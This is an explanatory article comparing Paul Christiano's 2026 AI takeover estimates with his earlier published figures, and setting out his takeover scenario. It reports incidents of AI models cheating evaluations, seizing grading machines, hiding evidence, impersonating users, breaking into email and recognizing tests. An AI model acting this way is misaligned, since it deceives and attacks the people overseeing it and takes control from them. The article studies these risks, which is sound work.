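# How Paul Christiano's November 2026 AI takeover estimates compare with his earlier views

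## Who Christiano is and what his probabilities refer to

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. In November 2026 he opened a series of three public lectures in Toronto by forecasting a high risk of AI takeover within three years, with the chance near 50% if development runs at full speed. An AI takeover is a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and humans can no longer stop them. In April 2023 he had put the chance of takeover at 22%, without specifying a date. The two figures cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, so the difference between them is not a useful measure of how much his view changed.

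From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the kind they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where he leads work on the internal workings of neural networks, and was technical director of the US AI Safety Institute, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. He still advises the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board, and in his government role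 he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano gives his forecasts as a private citizen and not on behalf of the board.

His warnings in the autumn of 2026 drew attention partly because of his earlier views. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe.

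### Two definitions of takeover

In April 2023, Christiano used "AI takeover" to mean an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping humans. He added that nobody would necessarily die and that the future might not even be terrible. But humanity would still have given up control over its destiny, which he thought would be pretty bad on average.

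In the opening lecture in Toronto, which Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*, Christiano described takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would fail. He compared this to a private individual trying to stop the US military, and said that Donald Trump would do no better against the AI systems than anyone in the audience.

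These definitions differ in at least one case. Suppose AI systems run the world, no human can overrule them, and they care a great deal about people. That is a takeover under the Toronto wording, read literally, but not under the 2023 definition, because the systems care about helping. In Toronto, Christiano probably did not have benevolent rulers in mind, since he immediately called the situation terrible.

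AI systems that are indifferent to people could also run most of the economy while governments keep the ability to switch them off. That falls short of takeover in the Toronto sense, and it probably doesn't meet the 2023 definition either, given the remark about control over destiny. Christiano had argued earlier that such an arrangement would not stay reversible. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, he reasoned that people who hand their affairs to a collective system much more powerful than themselves have no alternative to fall back on, and that the system could stop them if they tried to take control back. He expected that by then almost every actor in the world would be an AI system that did not want the change undone.

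So the idea that nobody could stop the AI systems was not new in 2026, even if he gave it more prominence. Read literally, the Toronto definition is a little wider, because it also covers rule by AI systems that are both unstoppable and kind. That addition seems much too small to explain the difference between 22% and about 50%.

### Takeover, mass death and a ruined future

People often ask researchers for their probability of "doom", which can mean a takeover, the death of most people, or a future permanently worse than it might have been. Christiano has distinguished between these outcomes for years. In 2023 he gave a 22% probability of takeover, a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% probability that the future would become irreversibly worse within the same ten years. He defined "most humans" as more than half and "powerful AI" as AI capable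 enough to make human labour obsolete.

These outcomes overlap but are not the same. A takeover may leave people alive, and Christiano thought the most likely reason would be that the AI systems cared about humans at least a little. Most people may also die without a takeover, for example in a war fought with weapons AI helped design. Humanity may spoil its future without either, by setting up a permanent dystopia or by making unwise commitments while technology changes too fast for people to think carefully. Christiano counted every takeover as a bad future, which is partly why the figure for a bad future is the largest.

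He made the same distinctions in Toronto. In the passage Wells quotes, Christiano called it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the planet became uninhabitable. Even if no one died, he said, a takeover would be roughly the end of human self-determination.

Press coverage blurred the difference between the most likely cause of death and a probable one. According to the subheading of *Driverless*, a top researcher says that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano said that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, a remark Gibbs (2026) used for the headline *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The most likely cause can still be improbable. If someone has a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident, a 20% chance of dying of heart disease, a 20% chance of dying of cancer and smaller chances of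 everything else, an AI accident is the most likely cause, but there is a 75% chance that something else kills them.

### Period, condition and event

A person can give two different risk estimates without changing their mind if the estimates cover different periods, assume different conditions or refer to different events.

A footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 9 September 2026) shows most clearly how his estimates depend on the period they cover. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³), so he evidently expected the annual risk to rise, to roughly 6% in each of the later two years if no such loss of control occurred in the first.

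A window can also start from an event instead of a calendar date. Christiano placed almost all of his 22% from 2023 within ten years of powerful AI, so if powerful AI arrives in 2028, the window ends in 2038. Someone who comes to expect powerful AI sooner will therefore see more risk in the next few years, but can leave the 22% unchanged.

The conditions attached to each estimate matter as much. Both September figures and the 22% are all-things-considered estimates, which already allow for the efforts that people will probably make to reduce the risk. Christiano gave the coin flip for a full-speed scenario, in which developers take no precautions that would slow them much. He told the Toronto audience that he hoped the real figure was lower because he hoped governments would step in. A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the chance of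 takeover within a year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher at full speed. The difference between a full-speed figure and an all-things-considered one depends on how likely people are judged to be to slow down and how much good it would do. An election or a treaty could therefore change the all-things-considered figure without changing the technical outlook.

Christiano's 2023 probabilities depended heavily on which event he was estimating. He gave 22% for any AI takeover, including one by smarter systems that AI itself builds later, 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans built, and 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover. A reader who saw the 11% in one article and the 22% in another might think he had doubled his estimate, but he gave both at the same time.

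Summaries tend to drop one of these qualifiers. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an otherwise careful commentary, summarizes Christiano's estimate as a 50% chance that things "end disastrously" if developers press ahead as fast as they can. This keeps the full-speed condition but omits the three-year timeframe and replaces a takeover with an unspecified disaster.

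Some of the variation is also noise. Christiano warned in 2023 that he might answer the same question with 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another, and in the September footnote he said he had no model that yields precise or stable estimates. A difference of a few percentage points between two of his statements is therefore weak evidence that his views changed.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as probabilities spread over many years. It is hard to interpret unless the forecaster names the level. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who debated in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), give dates for different levels. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it about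 as likely to come before that year as after it. These dates are 13 years apart, but the two forecasters also gave probabilities for the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress because AI does the work of improving AI. Christiano has also changed milestones, from powerful AI in his 2023 estimates to superintelligence in his 2026 ones. The two differ because a system could make most human labour obsolete without being far better than people at nearly everything.

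Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people disagree about how fast and abrupt it will be. Christiano explained in September how it could be fast. Once AI systems do all the research that improves AI, every improvement yields more and better researchers, who then find the next improvement. This feedback could be slowed by ideas getting harder to find and by the limited supply of computing power. He called the evidence very uncertain, but thought the feedback might be strong enough to outweigh both limits. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that in Toronto Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate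 effects to superhuman ability within a few months.

An early date for human-level AI does not imply a fast takeoff. AI could reach human level in 2027 and then improve slowly for a decade, or reach it in 2045 and far surpass it within a few months. Takeoff speed matters for risk because people need time to notice problems and react to them.

### Splitting a takeover estimate in two

A simple identity separates beliefs about timelines from beliefs about control:

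chance of takeover by a date = chance of superintelligence by that date × chance of takeover by that date, given superintelligence

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the identity works.

| Forecaster's view | Superintelligence by the date | Takeover, given superintelligence | Takeover by the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original view | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Expects superintelligence sooner | 40% | 40% | 16% |
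| Has less faith in human control | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Expects it sooner, has more faith in control | 40% | 20% | 8% |

A forecaster who moves from 8% to 16% may have learned something about the pace of AI progress or the difficulty of controlling AI, but readers can't tell which from the takeover figure alone. In the last row, the forecaster has revised both beliefs by a factor of two, but the changes cancel out and the published number stays the same. Anyone comparing only headline figures would miss both revisions.

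An earlier example of breaking a risk into factors is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which presents the case for catastrophe by 2070 as a series of numbered premises. The first is that it will be possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied them. Using only two factors is less detailed but requires guessing fewer probabilities.

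The identity holds only if a takeover requires superintelligence. If the forecaster in the top row also saw a 2% chance of takeover in the 80% of cases without superintelligence, that would add 1.6 percentage points, raising 8% to 9.6%. Christiano has not ruled such cases out. His 2023 estimate included takeovers that happen before human intellectual work becomes obsolete. Gibbs reported that Christiano, in Toronto, described how an AI system could recruit human allies, play groups with conflicting aims against each other, and leave the public unsure whether AI or the government was causing a crisis. A system that can do this needs less of an advantage over humans than one that must win alone. However, his case for danger in the next one to three years depends almost entirely on an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence, so the assumption introduces little error there, though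 it is less reliable for the 2023 figure.

Both factors also have to share a deadline and a condition. If superintelligence arrives a month before the deadline, only a month is left for a takeover, so over a short window the chance of takeover given superintelligence is lower than the chance that a takeover ever follows. When Christiano told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, he meant on the current trajectory, without a slowdown. That number belongs with a takeover estimate that also assumes no slowdown. The all-things-considered figure of about 10% allows for a slowdown, so dividing it by one in three would mix the two conditions.

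## The risk estimates he published before 2026

Until 2023 Christiano seldom gave a probability of AI takeover. He more often estimated how much worse the future would be, on average, because people fail to align AI. He put that loss at about 10% in 2019 and 10% to 20% in 2021. Because these figures are average losses, they are not directly comparable with the 22% probability of takeover he gave in April 2023. Converting one measure into the other removes much of the gap.

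### Two stories about failure

In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Christiano was unsure about the size of the problem. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that researchers could align "prosaic AI", his name for powerful systems made by scaling up existing techniques. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, thought trying this was very probably hopeless. Christiano gave himself a 50% to 60% chance of looking clearly right about this after 50 years, and a 10% to 20% chance of looking clearly wrong.

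His largest uncertainty was the difficulty of the technical problem. His second largest was how people would behave, such as how much developers would spend on safety and whether they could reach agreements. He also blamed competition for most of the danger, because developers who went slowly would fall behind those who went fast. He guessed that the problem might be a third as large without that pressure.

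In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Christiano told two connected stories about a world that uses AI widely without having solved alignment.

The first is about goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, so they come to dominate. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning, and repairing it is also left to AI trained on a measurable target. People do get richer for some time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

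In the second story, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training tries a vast number of ways a system could behave and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because good scores earn it trust and more important work. Rewarding systems for seeming helpful therefore doesn't separate those that are trying to help from those that act helpful to gain influence.

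Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He worried because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to seek influence.

The influence-seekers behave well as long as people could recover if all of them failed at once. Once recovery is no longer possible, a war or a serious cyberattack might set off a cascade of failures that leaves the AI systems in charge. The AI systems might also take control without violence. Military leaders could issue an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and discover that every available response depends on the same machines.

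*What failure looks like* gives no probability for either story. In the comments, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he was describing outcomes he thought less likely than not. He also corrected a Vox article that had taken "influence" to mean social influence. He meant the word to include control of the military, and he agreed with a commenter that robot armies were an important part of the second story.

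### An average loss of 10% to 20%

In August 2019, Christiano said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, an average that includes the cases in which nothing goes wrong. He called the number made up, but he was more confident that the loss was below 50%. He thought it was above 10% if AI arrived soon.

The 10% estimate covered a narrow kind of failure, in which people try to build AI that does what they want but end up with AI that isn't trying to. It left out most of the other things people worry about, and seems to have left out trouble from AI systems built by earlier AI systems. Christiano regarded that trouble as a problem for the earlier systems to solve, since they would be much smarter than he was and better placed to do so.

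Christiano began by assuming that very few things can each reduce the future's value by as much as 10%, since a hundred separate 10% losses would leave less than 0.003% of it (0.9¹⁰⁰). An argument for a loss above 10% therefore had to overcome a fairly strong presumption against it. He also presumed that people building an AI would try to make it do what they wanted.

Several "saving throws" kept his figure down. In role-playing games, a saving throw is a dice roll that lets a player escape harm. There might be no serious problem. If there was one, people might cope by trial and error, or work out a full solution on paper in advance. If all of that failed, they might decline to build the dangerous systems. Unaligned AI might also not turn out so badly, though he said this last possibility lowered his figure only a little.

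He gave rough odds for two of these. He thought it about two to one that a non-trivial problem existed, and he gave researchers at least a one-in-three chance of solving it completely on paper. If the two are independent, the chance of a real problem with no solution on paper is 44% (2/3 × 2/3). To reduce that to 10%, the remaining saving throws must succeed more than three times in four. The low figure therefore depended heavily on people coping with problems as they arose and holding back when necessary. Christiano himself saw a weakness in this, because a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to fail to coordinate.

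In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano gave 50-50 odds that researchers could develop an algorithm for aligning powerful AI that looks on paper as if it should work. He called this his biggest disagreement with the people around him, who mostly doubted it would happen but were glad for him to try.

In the same session, someone asked him to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and to explain why. His best guess was a fairly mundane failure in which developers had not even followed the best practices available and had fixed only the obvious problems. The remaining problems were still fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently, and things went badly wrong while everyone was yelling about it. A solution on paper would not help much in that case, because nobody would have used it.

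In December 2021 Christiano told Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. When Filan asked whether that figure assumed failure, Christiano said it did not, and that a complete failure would destroy close to 100% of humanity's potential.

An expected loss equals the chance of failure multiplied by the share of value lost if failure happens. If a failure destroys 90% of the future's value, an expected loss of 10% to 20% implies a chance of failure between 11% and 22%. If many failures are milder and the average loss is only 50%, the same expected loss implies a chance between 20% and 40%. Christiano never gave an average loss for the failures he expected, so the conversion is rough, but it puts his 2021 estimate close to the probabilities he published 16 months later.

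### The April 2023 probabilities

On the Bankless podcast in April 2023, Christiano estimated a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He also said that the overall chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level might be about 50/50. Later that month he wrote a short post giving a separate probability for each kind of bad outcome, largely because people had misread some figures he gave on a podcast.

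The post divides its three main figures into parts:

- The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build, and 7% for cases in which those systems do not take over but go on to build smarter ones, and a takeover happens later.
- The 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI consists of 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of AI or during the rapid change that follows it.
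- The 46% for an irreversibly worse future, over the same ten years, adds up the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other ways of spoiling the future, such as people driving themselves crazy.

Splitting these overlapping figures into outcomes that exclude each other shows how they fit together.

| Outcome | Probability | Part of the 22% (takeover) | Part of the 20% (most humans dead) | Part of the 46% (ruined future) |
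|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, most humans dead within ten years | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover, most humans still alive after ten years | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| No takeover, most humans dead | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| No takeover, most humans alive, future ruined in another way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

The last row is a remainder, not an estimate Christiano gave. It does not mean a 54% chance of a good future. One commenter pointed out that the 54% would include a dictatorship that lasted a thousand years and then ended, since that would be neither good nor irreversible.

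The table also counts the whole 22% as falling within the ten years. Christiano said only that almost all of it does, so a small part may belong to later takeovers. Half is also only a minimum for the share of takeovers in which most people die, because some takeovers that leave people alive for ten years could kill them later.

That October, Christiano told Patel that AI able to transform the world would more likely than not arrive after 2040, if at all. He therefore put most of his probability on the ten years ending after 2050 or never starting.

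Both remarks on Bankless fit the post. The 10% to 20% range contains the post's 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover, and it could be somewhat higher because "many" is a weaker condition than "most". The 50/50 remark is close to the post's 46% for a ruined future and would be hard to reconcile with its 22% for takeover. So Christiano had already publicly given a 50/50 estimate in April 2023, but it covered every way of ruining the future, including several that involve no takeover.

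The 10% loss he estimated in 2019 excluded risk from the AI systems that later AI would build, so it is best compared with the post's 15%, not its 22%. If such a takeover destroys 90% of the future's value, a 15% chance gives an expected loss of 13.5%, which is slightly above his 2019 figure and inside his 2021 range. He held all these numbers loosely, so there is no good evidence that his view of the risk changed much between 2019 and 2023.

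### The effort he was counting on

Christiano's 2023 figures are all-things-considered estimates, so they don't show how much risk he saw without precautions. When a reader pressed him on this in the comments, he first said he might put the chance of takeover at 50% with no policy effort, compared with 22% given realistic efforts.

He soon corrected this. The 50% was closer to his estimate for AI systems built by humans if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. His all-things-considered estimate for those systems was 15%. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, he would put the chance of an eventual takeover at 80% to 90%, provided nothing else went wrong first.

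The drop from 50% to 15% means he expected precautions to remove about 70% of the risk from human-built AI. Some of that reduction would not need government action. He was somewhat optimistic that companies would deal with the problem because they wanted a good product, or because their staff and leaders were at least modestly concerned.

However, he called the "no effort" condition seriously ambiguous, because a company that makes its product reliable may also be making it safer. The condition is also more extreme than the full-speed condition in his 2026 estimates, under which developers can still take any precaution that requires little time. The 50% from 2023 and the coin flip from 2026 therefore describe different situations.

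### Why he was not more pessimistic

The reader who pressed him put the chance of extinction, takeover or disempowerment at 95% or more if efforts to govern AI were absent or mostly ineffective. That condition explains part of the gap between 95% and 50%. Measures that prevented a takeover would count as effective, so assuming ineffective measures is close to assuming the bad outcome.

But there was also a real disagreement. Christiano said he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, and that arguments that it was a very strong default had not persuaded him. He added that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would bring the 22% to 44%.

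He said nobody knew whether AI systems would pretend to share their developers' goals, or whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones, which people can't check. He also thought it was unclear how much intellectual work AI would be doing before it could take over, and so how much it could help make its successors safe. He had little sympathy for anyone who was sure either that the risk was real and hard to fix or that it wasn't.

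Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI thought the problem was far harder than Christiano did. He discussed their arguments with AI Impacts in 2019, and his replies explain most of the disagreement.

One argument for high risk is that humans would accept only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI could have, so developers will probably fail to give it an acceptable one. Christiano answered that only a tiny fraction of all possible computer programs can do someone's taxes, yet programmers write them. He thought the risk depended on how well developers can select for the right goal, which the number of possible goals does not determine.

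MIRI also relied on an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, but humans ended up wanting many other things, so training an AI for one goal may produce a system that wants something else. Christiano imagined breeding an animal to be slightly smarter than humans but docile and friendly, and thought this might well work. The animal could then help breed the next, slightly smarter one. MIRI's researchers expected friendliness to break down over many such steps, while Christiano thought each generation might be better than the last at keeping the process on track. Neither side had found a way to settle the disagreement.

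Christiano and MIRI's researchers also disagreed about specific methods. In adversarial training, developers search for situations in which a model behaves badly and train it to stop. Christiano granted that a model might misbehave only when it sees a sign that is easy to recognise but very hard to produce, so testers would never trigger the bad behaviour. He thought researchers might close this gap by studying the model's internal workings, or by asking an attacker only to show how the model could conceivably go wrong. MIRI's researchers were sure that neither approach would address the core of the problem. He replied that a few failed attempts are weak evidence of impossibility, since problems often look hopeless at first and are then solved after ten years of work.

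His uncertainty about the evidence also made him more hopeful about how people would respond to AI risk. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, summarised his reasoning that if there is not yet good evidence for confident pessimism, most people's current lack of worry does not show that they will stay unworried as AI approaches human level. MIRI's researchers believed the case was already clear, so they saw the world's lack of interest as a bad sign for how it would respond later. Christiano expected that if the danger was real, the evidence would improve and people would act on it.

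This reasoning is a better argument against 95% than for 15%. Not knowing how hard a problem is is a reason to avoid extreme probabilities, but it is compatible with many numbers between them. Another commenter, using a different method, estimated a 24% chance of takeover and suspected that the agreement mostly showed how little information such figures carry. Christiano replied that his own figures did little more than quantify a basic view that takeover is a real possibility, not an exotic one, and that the world is reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover.

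Christiano had told AI Impacts what would change his mind. He wanted to see whether AI systems behave well to win trust that they can later betray, despite modest efforts to prevent it. He also wanted to see whether models learn and exploit things that simple human oversight misses, how institutions handle comparable problems, and how much progress alignment research makes.

Christiano does not appear to have published a new probability of takeover in 2024 or 2025, and readers kept using his 2023 figures. One reader compared him with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%. Buterin's figure for doom was much lower than Christiano's 46%, but he thought a bad outcome was far more likely to mean extinction. By his figures, at least three-quarters of bad futures involve extinction by 2050. For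 Christiano, the share involving extinction could be no higher than 43% (20% divided by 46%), even if everyone dies in every case where most humans die.

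## What he said in November 2026

Christiano published new probabilities in September 2026, two months before he spoke in Toronto. In November he gave more estimates in three lectures and a podcast, and defended his warnings in a television interview. The figures range from 4% to about 50%, depending on the period they cover and the conditions they assume.

### The September statement

On 9 September, Christiano explained why he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. He wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", based on the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company acted as the situation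 required.

His all-things-considered estimates of 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three look low given what else he wrote in the same statement. He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and wrote that most people could then die. He most likely gave a figure of only 4% because he doubted superintelligence would arrive within a year. He thought fully automating AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years, while OpenAI had predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. If full automation came in March 2028 and six months of automated research then produced superintelligence, it would arrive in September 2028, which is outside the one-year window but within the three-year one.

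Christiano also posted the text on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, as *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). Some readers discussed how much his new role had softened his tone. One thought it probably had, but still found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, perhaps because the risk had become more immediate. So his blunter language in November may partly reflect the setting, since he was then speaking for himself and not announcing a board appointment.

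### Three nights in Toronto

The Hinton Lectures are an annual public series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Christiano gave the 2026 lectures on the nights of 9 to 11 November. Hinton also spoke and, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, admitted that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

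Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells, he found it hard to say how high the risk was. But he said that if developers built AI as fast as possible, the chance of a takeover in those three years would be "something like a coin flip".

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, quotes that condition at greatest length. Christiano described developing AI as quickly as possible and "in the easiest way we can". The last phrase makes the condition a little stricter than speed alone, because developers taking the easiest route would also skip precautions that take effort but little time.

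He did not present this as his forecast of what developers will do. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely...*, reported that he said companies like OpenAI will not build as fast as they can. He also hoped that governments would slow development. But he said the risk "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

He attached no number to that last remark. The only three-year figure he has given that allows for such responses is the 15% from September. He may have raised it since, but his wording doesn't show whether he has, because a 15% chance of humanity permanently losing control of its future would also be exceptionally high by most standards.

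Christiano also saw "meaningful risk" in the next six to 12 months, although he placed much of the three-year risk later. He said the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming to people following the field closely, and that they had seen roughly what one might expect shortly before something really bad happened. He wanted people to react immediately rather than treat the issue as an abstract discussion.

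When he said that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, he gave no time limit. He was comparing causes of death over the rest of a person's life, which could be 60 years for a student in the audience, so the remark can be true even if the risk over the next three years is well below 50%. By "accident" he presumably meant an outcome no one intends, in which developers build a system that turns out to pursue something they did not want.

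### The podcast and the CNN interview

Patel published his interview with Christiano on 16 November. Christiano spoke as a private citizen, as he later did on CNN. He told Patel that the risk had gone from hypothetical to "pretty severe", even over the next six to 12 months. Patel asked whether he meant a risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in that time, and Christiano said yes.

Asked for a number, he said that the takeover risk for the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put it at "significantly more than 10%" if developers went full speed ahead, without precautions that slowed them much. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory, if developers do not slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, the full-speed risk for the year is at most roughly one-third, which places his estimate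 between 10% and 33%.

It is less clear how far his one-year estimate had risen since September. In relative terms, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, since it is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Someone who still believed 4% could therefore truthfully have given the same answer. Christiano's estimate had probably risen, since he used 10% as the baseline for his full-speed comparison and said the situation had been on his mind especially over the last few weeks. But his words were too imprecise to treat the podcast figure as exactly 10% and conclude that his estimate had grown to two and a half times its September level in ten weeks.

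He told Patel that if a rapid intelligence explosion led to superintelligence, people would quite likely lose control of the systems at some point along the way. He saw very little chance of a smooth transition. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he said it was urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or 12 months away. He thought three months was plausible enough that someone should be checking, though he did not predict it.

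In late November, the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper interviewed Christiano. *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim* (Hopkins, 2026) recounts the conversation in the style of a murder mystery and mostly in paraphrase, so it is unreliable for Christiano's exact words. By this account, Cooper read Christiano his Toronto statements about the three-year risk and the most likely cause of death, and Christiano stood by both. The rest of the account covers how a takeover might happen.

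The table lists what he said between September and November.

| Occasion | Event | Period | Condition | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | All things considered | 4% |
| Statement, 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 3 years | All things considered | 15% |
| Toronto, 9 November | Takeover | 3 years | None stated | "High risk" |
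| Toronto, 9 November | Takeover | 3 years | Fastest and easiest development | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Toronto, 9 November | Takeover | 3 years | Realistic policy responses | "Exceptionally high" |
| Toronto, 9 November | Takeover | 6 to 12 months | None stated | "Meaningful risk" |
| Toronto, 9 November | Death from an AI accident | Rest of a person's life | None stated | Likeliest cause for most of the audience |
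| Podcast, 16 November | Takeover | 1 year | None stated, apparently all things considered | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Podcast, 16 November | Takeover | 1 year | Full speed | Significantly more than 10% |
| Podcast, 16 November | Superintelligence | 1 year | Current trajectory, no slowdown | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |

### How he thinks a takeover could happen

Christiano's scenario begins with an AI company that has automated its own research. According to Hopkins, he said on CNN that AI systems may become good at building better AI before they become good at anything else. The outside world might then see only moderate effects from AI until shortly before a company had a superhuman system. That system could be dangerous even if the company never released it. Patel summarises him as arguing that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans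 would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

The motive comes from reinforcement learning, which developers use to train AI agents and which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In his September statement, Christiano argued that this could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that merely coincided with a high score during training. A system that mainly pursues the score could secure it by taking control of the scoring and stopping people from regaining control.

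Christiano supported this with incidents from 2026. He told Cooper about a July test in which an OpenAI model cheated to get a high score and then concluded that its developers would probably punish it. The model then launched a cyber operation to seize the machines that were grading it, and OpenAI had to take back the data centre. Christiano sees the episode as a small-scale version of the whole problem. He worries that a system caught this way will learn to avoid getting caught rather than to stop cheating.

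In Toronto, he described a case from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Field, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the project's maintainer became an obstacle, the agent hid evidence of its actions, created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

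Both incidents are good evidence that current AI systems sometimes deceive and attack people who obstruct their goals, but much weaker evidence that a system could defeat a company or a government. That part of the argument depends on future systems being far more capable.

Christiano expects the developer to be the first to lose control during an intelligence explosion. AI systems would be doing most of the research, and their overseers would rely heavily on tests to judge whether the systems were safe. But according to Gibbs, Christiano warned on the third night in Toronto that AI systems can already recognize a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. A system could therefore pass every test and still behave differently in use. Christiano also told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong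 and respond appropriately. He thought slowing down at that stage would have serious downsides, partly because rivals might steal the technology.

The system would then have to overcome resistance outside the company. Besides recruiting allies and setting groups against each other, it could spread confusion when a government tried to shut AI down, as Christiano described in his second lecture. People who couldn't agree on who the opponent was would struggle to act together, and the longer they hesitated, the harder the system would be to remove.

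He describes this last stage only in outline, and its plausibility depends heavily on how far the intelligence explosion has gone. A system much better than humans at almost everything would have many ways to win, so this stage can be plausible even if nobody can predict which one it would choose. If the explosion stalled near human level, the system would have to rely on human allies and public confusion, and a government that acted quickly might well stop it.

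Mowshowitz remarked that, except for the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. That is largely true of the AIs' motive. *What failure looks like* (2019) already described systems that behave well to gain trust and turn on people once it is safe to do so. But the danger there came from AI spread throughout an economy and military that had come to depend on it. In the 2026 account, the danger can begin in one company's data centre, before most of the world depends on AI.

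### Errors in the press coverage

The most serious error was a misattributed quotation. Under a headline about people ending up "dead or enslaved" within a year, Wilkins quoted Christiano as putting the chance of this at maybe 20%. The quotation came from Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Dellinger, whose article Wilkins cites, had attributed it correctly four days earlier.

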